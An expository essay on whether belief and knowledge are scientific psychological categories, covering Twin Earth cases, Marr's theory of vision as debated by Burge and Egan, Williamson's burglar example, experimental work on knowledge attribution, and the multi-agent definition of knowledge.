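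Other ideas and notions are origin-sensitive, meaning that the circumstances in which the person acquired them determine what they are about. Miles's older notion of Edward will be about Edward wherever Miles goes, whereas the result of Miles's bow depends on who is in front of him when he makes it. For origin-sensitive notions, compensation depends on the person's ability to recognise the same individual again. This usually works, but it can fail, as when Miles does not recognise the prince.

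Perry discussed the limiting case in "Thought Without Representation", another essay in the collection that contains "Circumstantial Attitudes and Benevolent Cognition". The inhabitants of an imaginary place, Z-land, never travel or communicate with people elsewhere, and they have no name for Z-land. When one of them sees rain and says "It is raining", the others close their windows and take umbrellas when they go out. The remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, although nothing in the speaker's words or thoughts stands for Z-land. The inhabitants don't need to represent Z-land, because the rain they see, the windows they close and the walks they take are all there.

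But suppose a Z-lander sees rain at home and just afterwards is carried abroad asleep. He wakes still in the state he would express by saying "It is raining", and takes an umbrella out into bright sunshine. If his belief is still about the weather in Z-land, it may be true, but he doesn't need the umbrella. Compensation would then really fail, because a true belief would lead to a movement that does not get him what he wants. If his belief is now about the weather where he is, it is false, and the condition does not apply. Which is right depends on whether the belief is origin-sensitive or context-sensitive, and that may be hard to say, because no part of the belief stands for a place.

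The same question arises if Stich's frozen man wakes in Iceland and sets out to pick strawberries. Stich counts the man's belief as false. If so, compensation has not failed, but only because the condition no longer applies to him.

### The traveller among XYZ

Natural kinds are a harder test because a person can keep thinking about a liquid that is no longer nearby. Suppose someone carries Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth while Oscar is asleep. He wakes up thirsty, sees a glass of XYZ, thinks "that's water" and drinks it. At least at first, his thought is still about H2O. In Crimmins and Perry's terms, his idea of water would be origin-sensitive.

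Oscar's belief that the glass contains water is false, so he is not a counterexample to the condition. Whether he gets what he wants depends on how we describe his desire. He fails without noticing if he wants to drink water, but succeeds if he wants to quench his thirst, because XYZ quenches thirst as well as water does.

Oscar's double, who has lived on Twin Earth all his life, is in the same internal state and drinks from a similar glass. The double's belief is about XYZ and is true, so compensation explains why he gets what he wants. It cannot explain Oscar's success in the same way, because Oscar's belief is false. But the two men have the same thirst, make the same movement, swallow the same liquid and feel the same relief. An explanation that covers both men would be better than one that covers only the double. The two men share narrow content and syntax but differ in wide content,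 so Stich and Fodor have the advantage in this case.

It lies there because nothing Oscar wants, apart from water itself, depends on the difference between the two liquids. Suppose instead that he wants to warm his dinner with quicklime, a powder that becomes very hot when mixed with water, and that XYZ has no effect on quicklime. Oscar pours the liquid on the powder and his dinner stays cold. The natural explanation is that he was right that water heats quicklime but wrong that this liquid was water. That explanation uses wide content and correctly identifies his mistake. If his word "water" had already come to refer to XYZ, he would instead have been right about what was in the glass and wrong about what it does to quicklime.

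Circumstances can differ in this way in everyday life too. Ann looks at her cup and then turns to the newspaper. Her husband swaps the cup for an identical one, and she reaches out without looking and drinks. If she wanted tea, the swap makes no difference, but if she wanted that particular cup because it belonged to her grandmother, her movement has failed to get it, and we explain this by saying she falsely believed that her grandmother's cup was still there. Everyday explanations work in such cases because swaps are unusual and people can generally find out about them. Compensation holds across enough circumstances for ordinary life, but not across all the circumstances that philosophers can imagine for a replica.

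### Does this make belief a scientific category?

Compensation explains well why the everyday practice works. People usually know far more about each other's surroundings than about each other's brains. If the contents of beliefs and desires vary in step with the results of movements, people can predict those results from the contents, even though they know almost nothing about the states that cause the movements. So the success of folk psychology is no evidence that its categories depend only on what is inside the head.

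A scientific reconstruction also needs a law that uses the category of believing. The obvious candidate is that people tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. This generalisation uses belief, desire, truth and satisfaction, all in the wide sense, but it mentions no particular content. It therefore does not require a separate law about people who believe that water is wet or that Kripke was born in Nebraska. Stich's 1978 conclusion was about particular properties of this kind, such as believing that water is wet. If the generalisation is a scientific law, believing is a scientific category, and the particular properties enter science only as instances of it.

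Stich could answer that the contents are not needed to explain the result. The formula for the result, *R(m(s), c)*, contains the internal state, the movement and the circumstances, but not *B* or *D*. A scientist who knew the state and the circumstances could work out what the person would achieve without asking what the person believed or wanted. On this view, content is a convenient substitute for information about the brain, and a theory that included that information would not need content.

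The formula contains everything needed to work out each result, so Stich's scientist could predict that Ann will end up holding cup 1. But the scientist could not say that she had succeeded, and a list of results would not include the fact that people whose beliefs are true tend to get what they want. This fact holds for people in different internal states who make different movements in different places, and it is hard to see how anyone could state it without mentioning those people's beliefs and desires. It also seems worth explaining, since the badly wired woman shows that it might not have held.

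Stich could accept this fact but say that it concerns how people fit into their surroundings, whereas psychology explains only what replicas have in common. He had already divided knowing into a psychological part and a part that depends on the outside world. He could likewise divide killing Caesar into a movement, which psychology explains, and Caesar's position, which it does not. The compensation argument shows that anyone who accepts this division must give up explaining, within psychology, most of what people ordinarily want to know when they ask why somebody did something, but it does not refute the division. Whether psychology should accept that restriction depends partly on a separate dispute about whether relations to the surroundings can be causal powers.

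Stich complained in 1983 that belief reports are vague and depend on the speaker. Compensation does not address this complaint, but Crimmins and Perry answer part of it. In their view, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" can be true in one conversation and false in another, even though Pierre's beliefs are definite and have not changed, because he has two notions of London and the speaker may be talking about either one.

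This does not help with Mrs. T, who does not have a separate notion of McKinley for each conversation. It is unclear whether the state that survives her memory loss still has the content that McKinley was assassinated. Crimmins and Perry allow that a belief's content depends partly on its connections with the rest of the person's mind, but this does not settle how many of those connections a person can lose before the belief loses its content. Until *B(s, c)* has a definite value for people like her, we cannot use the compensation condition to determine whether their beliefs lead them to what they want.

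## Content fixed by the environment in the science of vision

Stich defended the principle of autonomy partly by pointing to the success of theories that obey it. In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge replied that David Marr's successful theory of human vision violates the principle, because it classifies visual states partly by what normally causes them in the outside world.

### Marr's theory

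The image on the retina is two-dimensional, but people see objects in three dimensions. In *Vision* (1982), Marr asks how the visual system gets from one to the other. Francescotti (1991), in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*, explains that Marr answered such questions at three levels and illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why this suits its purpose. A cash register adds, and addition suits shopping because, for example, the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding the units first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The hardware level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps.

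One of the first tasks in vision is to find edges, where brightness changes sharply. Marr and Hildreth proposed that the retina blurs the image slightly, which removes random fluctuations, and then measures how the slope of the brightness changes at each point. The formula is:

∇²G * I(x, y)

*I(x, y)* is the intensity of the light at each point of the image. *G* is the blur, a weighted average over nearby points, and ∇² measures the change in slope. The asterisk means that the retina applies this filter across the whole image. Here is a simplified version along a single line, without the blur:

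| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Change in slope | | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | |

Each number in the bottom row is the sum of the two neighbouring intensities minus twice the intensity at that position. At position 4, this gives 10 + 40 − 40 = 10. The bottom row goes from positive to negative between positions 4 and 5, where the brightness rises fastest. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing.

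A single zero-crossing may not correspond to anything in the scene, so the visual system uses filters of several sizes. Where their zero-crossings coincide, Marr took them to have a single external cause. This inference depends on the fact that the causes of sudden changes in brightness have definite locations, rather than being spread across the scene as waves would be. These causes are shadows and other changes in lighting, changes in the distance or orientation of a surface, and changes in how much light it reflects.

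Other visual processes rely on other facts. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid object, not all in one plane, are enough to determine how the points are arranged in space. A visual system that treats moving points as parts of rigid objects will therefore usually get shapes right in a world where most things are rigid. The system can rely on this fact without containing any statement that things are rigid.

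### Burge's shadows and cracks

Imagine a woman whose visual system enters a certain state whenever she looks at a thin shadow of a particular size. Very occasionally, a shallow crack of the same size causes the same state. According to Burge, the state represents a shadow, so she misperceives the crack.

In another possible world, there are no such shadows and cracks normally cause the state, perhaps because light obeys different laws there. A replica of the woman has lived there all her life. The same patterns of light have reached her eyes, and her body and brain have the same physical history. Burge holds that the replica's state represents a crack, so she perceives cracks correctly. The marks are too small to affect either woman's survival, which makes it easier to suppose that their lives have been physically alike.

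Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, sets out the argument behind this example in seven steps, which reduce to five:

1. Marr's theory attributes content to visual states and classifies some of them by their content.
2. The content of a visual state depends on what normally causes it.
3. Different things could normally cause the same physical state in two replicas.
4. So the replicas' visual states could differ in content.
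5. So Marr's theory can classify replicas' states differently, which the principle of autonomy forbids.

Unlike the "arthritis" case, this argument does not depend on language, so it could also apply to infants and animals. The dissertation *Individualism and the Cognitive Sciences* argues for a similar conclusion about Marr's theory, a theory of concepts and Winograd's program about blocks. Fodor had used the same program to illustrate methodological solipsism.

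Burge supported step 2 with examples of how Marr decided what visual states represent. People often see a silhouette as a solid object. Marr worked out what would have to be true of objects and their outlines for this to succeed. He inferred that the visual system represents objects using generalised cones, the shapes made by moving a cross-section along an axis. Burge took this to show that Marr's theory would attribute different representations to a species that successfully detected different properties, even if its physical mechanisms were the same as ours.

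Francescotti replies that a theorist can use facts about the surroundings to find out what a state represents without making the content depend on those facts. In the same way, a detective can work out a burglar's shoe size from a footprint, though the size doesn't depend on the footprint. Even a theory that identified mental states with brain states would have to specify the surroundings in which vision works, since it fails in total darkness. Francescotti concludes that Marr's theory is neutral about whether replicas can differ in content. This weakens the support Burge draws from Marr's methods, but it does not show that the two women's states have the same content.

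### Segal's more general content

In "Seeing What Is Not There" (1989), Gabriel Segal argued that the two women's visual states have the same content in both worlds. On his reading, each woman's state represents something general enough to include both shadows and cracks. When the first woman looks at a crack, her visual state is therefore accurate, though it does not distinguish cracks from shadows.

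Segal thought that what a state represents at one stage of processing depends closely on what the next stage uses. If no later stage treats a mark as a shadow rather than a crack, there is little reason to say that the state represents a shadow. Marr's account of edges supports Segal, because coinciding zero-crossings can come from a shadow or from a change in the surface, and the filters do not distinguish the two.

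Egan objects that a content shared by all replicas would have to cover every possible normal cause. "Crack or shadow" would be too narrow if ink lines caused the state in a third world. Segal could choose "thin dark line", which covers all three, but in a world with different optical laws the cause might be neither thin nor dark. Egan thinks such an unspecific content would explain no more than a description of the retinal image could.

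Depth is a better example for Burge. The two eyes see a nearby object from slightly different positions, so the object's place differs in the two images. The visual system uses this difference, called disparity, to work out how far away the object is. The distances and orientations of visible surfaces make up Marr's 2.5-D sketch, which the visual system builds after detecting edges. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) considers a world where light travels along bent paths. The same mechanism would produce the same numbers from the same disparities there, but the numbers would not give the distances of objects. It is hard to think of a general content that includes both depth and whatever the numbers might correspond to in that world.

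Burge no longer attributes content to the earliest visual states. In *Reply to Block* (Burge 2014), he writes that they correlate with features of the surroundings, and have the function of doing so, but are neither accurate nor inaccurate. So his argument now has to concern perception proper, such as seeing that a surface is a certain distance away, rather than the zero-crossings that help produce it.

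### Egan's mathematical function

Egan agrees with Burge that the contents theorists assign to visual states are usually wide, but denies that Marr's theory classifies the states by those contents. She thinks Burge mistook the explanations that make the theory easier to understand for part of the theory. The theory itself describes a mathematical function, the steps that compute it and the neurons that carry out the steps, all of which replicas share.

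The edge-detection formula in Marr's theory of vision takes one array of numbers and produces another. It has no terms for shadows, cracks or surfaces, yet Marr accepted it as an adequate description of what the retina computes. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, adds that Marr warned against assuming that the "edges" and "bars" in an early representation matched the boundaries of objects. Later stages process these edges and bars according to their position, length, width and orientation in the image.

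Egan also borrows an example from Martin Davies. Suppose that a component of someone's visual system, the "visex", is physically identical to a component of some creature's auditory system, the "audex". The visex helps to represent surfaces and the audex sounds. If surgeons swapped them, neither the person nor the creature would behave any differently. Egan concludes that the two components perform the same computation, although people would assign them different contents. Davies had used the example to argue the opposite, that the two components are in psychologically different states. He could accept that the swap shows they are interchangeable and still say that a theory of vision should classify their states by the jobs they do.

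Christopher Peacocke objected that a theory that explains only states described without content doesn't explain why people are in states that have content. A theory of vision, for instance, is supposed to explain how people see depth, not just how their brains produce certain numbers. Egan replied that the mechanism would compute the same function anywhere, but that doing so would enable an organism to see only in some surroundings. Theorists show why by interpreting some of the mechanism's states as representing depth. The interpretation has to use wide content because the question is about seeing in particular surroundings.

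### The explanatory gloss

Egan has developed this view for more than thirty years. In 1992 she compared contents to the models physicists use to make equations intelligible, such as James Clerk Maxwell's picture of lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes. Later, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, she distinguished mathematical content from cognitive content. The edge filter's inputs and outputs have mathematical content because they stand for the numbers the function takes and produces. A state has cognitive content if it represents something like an edge or a distance.

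Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) applies the view to everyday talk about the mind as well as to science. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (Egan 2026), she says that attributing content never requires a special relation between a mental state and what it represents. She calls cognitive content a "gloss", an informal description that theorists choose for some purpose. For example, a certain state in a frog's brain correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. A theorist studying how the frog survives may say that the state represents food, while one studying how the mechanism works may say that it represents a small dark moving thing.

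Egan says that a complete computational theory also includes an ecological component, which is a set of general facts about an organism's normal surroundings. These facts explain why computing a given function lets the organism succeed there. In 1999 she said that we must attribute content to explain how a computation amounts to seeing. She now thinks the ecological facts can explain the organism's success even if no one treats its states as representations, so content has a smaller role in her later account.

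The ecological component also reduces the disagreement between Egan and Burge. Two replicas might be in the same computational states, but if light behaved differently around each of them, a theorist would need different facts to explain why only one could see depth. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, stress that Marr's computational level covers why a system computes something as well as what it computes. Egan holds that the surroundings help explain why but do not affect which states the system is in, while Burge thinks they also affect its states.

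### Does the mathematical function depend on the surroundings?

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that the surroundings help to determine even which function a system computes. His example is an electronic component called a gate, which has two inputs and one output. Each can be at a high or low voltage:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | high |
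| high | low | high |
| high | high | high |

If high voltage means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND.

Suppose engineers install the gate in a mechanical arm. High input voltages indicate pressure on the left or right side of its gripping surface, and a high output indicates pressure on at least one side. We can then explain how the arm moves by saying that the gate computes OR. In another arm with the same gate, low voltages indicate pressure, and a low output indicates pressure on both sides. We can explain how that arm moves by saying that the gate computes AND.

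The difference comes from how each gate is connected to the rest of its arm, and those connections would be part of the internal state if the gate were in a brain. So the example alone does not show that whole replicas can compute different functions. Shagrir thinks the same ambiguity can arise for an entire system, in which case only facts outside the system could determine which function it computes. Egan could describe the gate by its voltages alone, without OR and AND. But Shagrir points out that mathematical content would then be a gloss too, whereas Egan had made it part of the theory.

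Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects to the argument from the frog's many possible contents. Scientists may be unable to say exactly what an animal's state represents, but it does not follow that the state represents nothing or that its content depends on their interests. Orlandi also thinks Egan assumes what she needs to prove when she says that the same state could have had another content. An aneroid barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and whether a visual state and its auditory counterpart are the same kind of state may likewise depend on what each is for.

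Another objection, from Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, is that neuroscientists identify a representation in the brain by first deciding what it might represent and then looking for activity that correlates with it. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that they must look for activity that correlates with something, such as a feature of a stimulus. But what a state correlates with need not be its content, as the frog example shows, and a finished theory need not classify a state by what scientists used to find it. The objection would be stronger if neuroscientists could identify nothing that several instances of brain activity had in common except that they represented the same thing.

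### From vision to belief

If Burge is right, a successful theory in psychology violates the principle of autonomy. To keep the principle, Stich would have to argue that Marr ought to have classified visual states differently. Burge's conclusion would weaken Stich's 1978 argument against belief, but it would not provide any scientific laws about belief.

Beliefs differ from early visual states in several ways. The visual system tracks a limited range of properties, such as brightness, depth and orientation, and the same sorts of things normally cause the same visual states in different people. People can believe almost anything, including that there is no greatest prime number, and it is hard to say what normally causes that belief. What a person believes may also depend on how others use a word, which has no obvious parallel in edge detection. Early vision also uses very little of what a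 person believes, so memory loss like Mrs. T's raises no problem for it. Stich's reply to Egan, that visual content may differ in kind from everyday content, therefore has some force against Burge too.

These differences also make it risky to infer from Egan's account of vision that content is only a gloss on belief. Knoll (2015) argues in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* that theories do not need content to classify states in highly encapsulated processes, which use only a restricted range of information. Knoll thinks they do need it for processes that can draw on anything a person believes. If so, Egan could be right about edge detection but wrong about belief.

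Burge also argued that psychologists' beliefs about their subjects' minds are not needed to show that belief content is wide, since psychologists describe beliefs using ordinary "that"-clauses, and these express wide content. Brian Loar questioned whether it follows that psychologists classify beliefs by their wide content. He imagined a diary whose author lived on either Earth or Twin Earth. An entry reads "No swimming today; the water is too rough." A reader can explain why the author did not swim without knowing which planet she lived on. Egan takes this to show that psychologists might classify beliefs narrowly even though the sentences they use have wide content. But the example works partly because rough H2O and rough XYZ are equally bad for swimming. When Oscar tries to heat his dinner with quicklime and XYZ, an explanation of why he fails has to distinguish XYZ from H2O.

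In her book, Egan compares belief reports to measurements. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we locate its temperature on a scale, but we don't imply that temperature has all the properties of numbers. Similarly, when we say that someone believes that it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in that person, without implying that the causes are like a sentence. Orlandi replies that this does not explain why "it is raining" picks out causes of rain-related behaviour and not, say, of uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that the person has a representation of rain.

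Even Egan allows that some psychological theories may classify states differently from Marr's. In 1991 she argued that how a theory should classify them depends on what the theory is for. A theory of the mechanism behind an ability will probably use categories that replicas share. Social psychology takes people's abilities for granted and explains how they behave in particular surroundings, so she expected its categories to depend on those surroundings. Many theories that use the concept of belief are of this second kind.

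## "Knows that" as an explanatory category

Stich's claim that knowledge adds nothing psychologically relevant to belief rests on the example of a student writing a single examination answer. Timothy Williamson quotes the claim in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) and argues against it with examples of behaviour that lasts longer.

### The burglar

A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although the longer he stays the more likely someone is to catch him. Williamson asks what state the burglar was in when he entered that led him to search for so long. A reasonable answer is that he knew there was a diamond in the house.

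Williamson thinks it would be a worse explanation to say that the burglar believed there was a diamond in the house, or even that he believed it truly. The burglar might have believed it only because someone had told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would then have been right that there was a diamond in the house, but after looking under the bed he would probably have changed his mind and left. If he knew that there was a diamond in the house, his belief did not depend on a false premise like this one, so he was more likely to keep searching.

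Some invented figures show how knowledge could be the better predictor. Suppose that 200 burglars break into houses.

| State on entering | Burglars | Search all night |
|---|---|---|
| Knows there is a diamond | 50 | 45 |
| Believes it truly but does not know it | 50 | 15 |
| Does not truly believe it | 100 | 10 |

Of the burglars who know, 90% search all night, compared with 60% of all those who have a true belief. But a good predictor should also pick out most of the people who search all night, so Williamson uses the correlation coefficient. It is 1 if a condition and a piece of behaviour always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the proportion of burglars who meet the condition, *c* the proportion who search all night and *b* the proportion who do both, the formula is:

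ρ = (b − cd) / √[c(1 − c) × d(1 − d)]

In the example, 35% of the burglars search all night, 25% know that there is a diamond, and 22.5% do both. The correlation between knowing and searching all night is therefore about 0.67, compared with about 0.52 for true belief.

The result depends on how often the burglars discover that a premise is false. If 40 of the 50 burglars in the second row searched all night, the correlation would be 0.75 for true belief and only 0.49 for knowledge. Williamson accepts that action often correlates more closely with belief or true belief than with knowledge, but he needs only some cases in which it does not.

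### Would a lasting true belief explain as much?

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*, reply that the useful part of these explanations is that the belief lasts. In another of Williamson's examples, a man knocks at a door and the person inside keeps quiet. If the visitor knows that the person is in, he will probably take offence, but if he merely believes it, however confidently, he may decide from the silence that he was wrong. Magnus and Cohen answer that a visitor whose true belief will survive scrutiny is just as likely to take offence as one who knows, and that we can describe his belief without mentioning knowledge.

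Lasting true belief might even be the better predictor, because people can forget what they know or wrongly talk themselves out of it. Suppose the 60 all-night searchers in the first two rows of the table are exactly the burglars whose true belief lasts until morning. The correlation between having such a belief and searching all night is then about 0.89.

Magnus and Cohen defend explaining what someone does by a belief that "will survive", which may seem illegitimate because it describes the belief partly by what happens later. They reply that the belief survives before the visitor takes offence. They add that whatever will make it survive is already there when he knocks, and that a theory of how beliefs persist should identify it.

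Williamson doubts that anyone can give such a description without mentioning knowledge. "A true belief that does not rest on a false premise" fails because the house may contain misleading evidence that the burglar would find, such as a forged receipt for the sale of the diamond. A stubborn belief would survive the receipt, but people often know things without being stubborn about them. Williamson expects every substitute that differs from knowledge to predict different behaviour in some cases. He may be right, but the substitute could predict better than knowledge in some of those cases. Magnus and Cohen need a condition that explains the behaviour, whether or not it is equivalent to knowing.

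Stich cannot simply adopt their reply. Suppose that two burglars who are identical atom for atom break into different houses, each having read the same words in a letter about a diamond inside. One letter is genuine and the other is a hoax, but the house in the hoax happens to contain a diamond too. The second burglar finds drafts of the hoax in a desk and goes home. Both men had true beliefs when they broke in, but only the first man's belief would last. Whether a true belief lasts therefore depends on circumstances, so the principle of autonomy excludes lasting true belief along with knowledge.

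Stich could say that each burglar's inner state explains each of his movements, and that the drafts explain why the second man's inner state changed. This accounts for both nights in detail, but it gives no general account of which burglars stay until morning. Williamson makes a similar point about explanations that specify everything inside and outside a person. They may guarantee the result, but they include many details that made no difference to it and leave out what the case has in common with others.

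### Can the inner part of knowledge be separated?

Stich treated knowing as a hybrid of a psychological part and conditions on the outside world. If the psychological part were just believing, anyone with a true belief could be in exactly the same mental state as someone who knows. Williamson gives a counterexample that does not depend on the believer's surroundings. Someone may have a true belief that garlic is healthy, but for reasons so confused that nobody who thought in exactly that way could know it. So the psychological part would at least have to include believing for good enough reasons.

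Williamson also argues that knowledge is not simply an inner condition plus an outer one, however rich the inner condition is. Suppose an election was rigged, and Mary and John each tell a voter so. One of them is trustworthy and the other is not, and the voter believes only one of them.

| Case | Whom the voter trusts | Who is trustworthy | Does the voter know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | Mary | Yes |
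| 2 | John | John | Yes |
| 3 | Mary | John | No |

In case 3 the voter is the same inside as in case 1, and the surroundings are the same as in case 2. If knowledge consisted of an inner condition and a separate outer condition, case 3 would meet both, and the voter would know. Williamson concludes that knowledge is not a combination of this kind.

Magnus and Cohen point out that philosophers can divide mental states into parts without treating the parts as independent. In this example, the outer condition could be that the person the voter trusts is trustworthy, which involves both the voter's inner state and the world. Stich's account of remembering has this form, because it requires the event to have caused the memory trace that the person now has. The argument therefore does not refute his hybrid analysis, but it does give a reason to doubt that the inner part alone explains behaviour.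 The voter in case 3 relies on someone who may well be exposed as a liar, so she is more likely than the voter in case 1 to change her mind later, although the two are now the same inside.

### Turri's experiments on prediction

Williamson's examples are persuasive partly because it is natural to ask "Does he know that I'm in?" before deciding whether to hide. Psychologists have tested whether people rely on judgements about knowledge when they predict behaviour.

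In *Knowledge Attributions and Behavioral Predictions*, Turri gave 403 people in the United States a story about Laurie, who is following Josh through a city. Josh turns into an alley and enters apartment 16E. Laurie's partner then phones to ask where Josh is staying. Some participants read that Laurie had a clear view of the alley, and others read that something blocked her view. Other versions replaced sight with hearing, evidence or clues. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how far they agreed that Laurie thinks Josh is in apartment 16E, that she knows it, and that she will say it.

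The knowledge and belief ratings both helped to predict the third rating, but the knowledge rating was the stronger predictor. When Turri controlled for the other factors, an extra point on the knowledge scale went with an extra 0.53 points on the prediction, compared with 0.36 for belief. The two ratings and whether Laurie had the information together accounted for about 81% of the variation in predictions.

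The behaviour in this experiment was an assertion, which may have favoured knowledge. People tend to think that speakers should say only what they know, so they may expect Laurie to follow that rule. Participants also made all three ratings themselves, and a correlation between those ratings does not show that one judgement produced another.

In a second experiment, Turri told participants the character's mental state. In a typical text, a woman driving towards an intersection either "thinks" or "knows" that her destination is to the south. Participants then saw a prediction, such as that she will turn south, and pressed a key as quickly as they could to say whether it was right. Each participant judged 32 predictions. Among the 72 people whose results Turri analysed, the average response took 915 milliseconds after "knows" and 972 after "thinks". People were not more accurate overall after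 "knows", and when the prediction was correct they were slightly less accurate (95.5%, compared with 97.7% after "thinks").

The delay might arise because "thinks" suggests doubt. Saying that the woman thinks her destination is to the south may seem to hint that it isn't. Turri considers a related objection, that belief comes in degrees and so takes longer to assess. He replies that this would explain why people rely on knowledge, and that people also speak of knowing something better or worse. Whatever causes the delay, people expect the woman to turn south whether she knows or merely believes that her destination is there. The experiment is therefore evidence about how easily people make a prediction, and it includes no case in which knowledge would lead to different behaviour than belief.

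### Do people understand knowledge before belief?

Turri also co-wrote *Knowledge before Belief*, a review of much wider evidence, with Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues. It argues that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. In one experiment it describes, chimpanzees competing for hidden food behaved differently depending on whether a competitor had seen where the food was, but they did not distinguish a competitor with a false belief from one who was merely ignorant. Some later studies suggest that apes can represent false beliefs, though researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

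Other experiments test true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. In one version of the Maxi story, Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, eats some, thinks of putting it in the green cupboard, and then puts it back in the red one. His belief is still true, but according to Phillips and colleagues he no longer knows where the chocolate is. Children aged four to six often fail to predict that he will look in the red cupboard, though they can predict correctly when he knows where the chocolate is.

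Monkeys behaved similarly in an experiment by Horschler, Santos and MacLean. A person saw a piece of fruit go into one of two containers, and then a screen blocked her view. The monkeys still seemed to expect her to reach for the fruit there if the container briefly moved off it and back while her view was blocked, but not if the fruit briefly left the container and returned. A belief that the fruit was in its original place would have been true in both cases, so an animal that simply tracked true beliefs should have made the same prediction each time.

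Phillips and colleagues report that adults are quicker to decide whether someone "knows" something than whether they "think" it. The same holds in French, where the word for "thinks" is the more common word. If people worked out what someone knows by first working out what they believe, judgements about belief should be faster. In another study, participants read about Kate, an unconfident student who has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times. In the examination she decides to "just guess" and correctly writes 1603. Most participants said she knew the answer, but only a small minority said she believed it.

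Several commentators disputed the review's conclusion or asked for more explanation:

- *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief* (2021) points to numerous cases in which belief appears to come before knowledge in children's development.
- Bender and Gatewood, in *Knowledge is belief*, argue that the relation between the two is more complex, and that culture and language shape it.
- Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, accepts that people attribute knowledge faster but says that the review does not explain why.
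- Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, says that because anyone who knows something also believes it truly, it can be hard to explain why an action seems to come from one state and not the other.

One possible answer to Westra's question is that people can attribute knowledge by using their own picture of the world and marking which parts of it another person shares. To attribute a belief that may be false, they have to keep a second picture separate from their own.

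The order in which children learn the two concepts also bears on how philosophers analyse knowledge. Antilici explains in *Knowledge First* that if the concept of belief were a component of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first. But even if they acquire the concept of knowledge first, this does not settle whether knowing causes people to act. Stich's claim was about the states that produce behaviour, and a theory of those states might not use the terms in which people find it easiest to think about others.

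Phillips and colleagues themselves think that the basic ability to attribute knowledge is poorly suited to predicting behaviour. It doesn't help when the other person is mistaken, and it may not help when they know more, because someone who knows only that Sally knows where the ball is cannot tell where she will look. They suggest that the ability evolved for learning from others, since someone who knows this about Sally can ask her where the ball is. This would explain why people care so much about knowledge even if belief is often the better guide to what someone will do.

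### Attributing too much knowledge

People also make mistakes about what others know. Bio and Khemlani, in *Naïve epistemics*, gave participants problems about a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if the library contains a globe, the password must be "pear". The library does contain a globe, so the password is "pear". Many people concluded that Taylor knows the password, although Taylor has no way of finding out about the globe. Bio and Khemlani call this an omniscience error.

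In their first experiment, 54 people built their answers from a set of phrases on a screen, and 44% of the answers were omniscience errors. In some problems, the character was in the same room as the object and could have seen it, so the conclusion was not unreasonable. But the rate was still 33% when the character was elsewhere. A later version stated outright that the participant knew about the object and the character did not, and the rate fell to 27%. It fell to 17% in another version that asked directly what the participant or the character could conclude.

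The phrases on the screen included "knows" and "believes", which may have encouraged people to mention mental states. When 55 participants typed their own answers, the rate was 13%. Omniscience errors are therefore common, but their rate depends a good deal on the task.

Bio and Khemlani explain the errors by supposing that people imagine a situation and tag it with the name of the person who has it in mind. In the example, people imagine a globe in the library together with the password "pear" and tag this picture as Taylor's knowledge. When they learn that there really is a globe, they should form a separate picture of the facts, but to save effort, some add the new fact to the picture already tagged as Taylor's.

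In a further experiment with 36 participants, people who were told that Amari believes that Riley knows that an animal is a buzzard answered 81% of the time that it must be a buzzard. This does not follow, because Amari may be wrong about what Riley knows. "Knows" implies truth, but people do not always keep track of who is claiming that someone knows. Everyday attributions of knowledge can be quick and confident without being reliable, so the ease of using "knows" is limited evidence about whether it belongs in a science of behaviour.

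### An exact definition for systems of agents

Computer scientists gave "knows" a precise meaning in the 1980s. They wanted to reason about networks in which each machine has only partial information about the others. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and colleagues developed a definition for this purpose, and Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi set it out in *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995). It uses four notions:

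- An agent's **local state** is everything stored inside it at a given moment.
- A **run** is one possible history of all the agents and their surroundings.
- A **system** is a set of runs, which represents everything that could happen.
- A **point** is a particular time in a particular run.

A point *(r, m)* is time *m* in run *r*, and *rᵢ(m)* is agent *i*'s local state at that point. Agent *i* knows *p* at *(r, m)* if *p* is true at every point *(r′, m′)* of the system where *i* has the same local state, that is, where *r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m)*.

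Suppose a robot has a sensor pointed at a door, and its local state is just the latest reading. At first, the system contains only histories 1 and 2.

| History | Door | Sensor | Robot's local state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Working | "Open" |
| 2 | Closed | Working | "Closed" |
| 3 | Closed | Stuck | "Open" |

In history 1 the robot knows that the door is open, because the door is open in every history in which the reading is "open". If we add history 3, in which the sensor sticks, the same reading is compatible with a closed door, so the robot in history 1 no longer knows that the door is open. Adding history 3 changes only what else could have happened; the robot's local state, its sensor and the door in history 1 stay the same.

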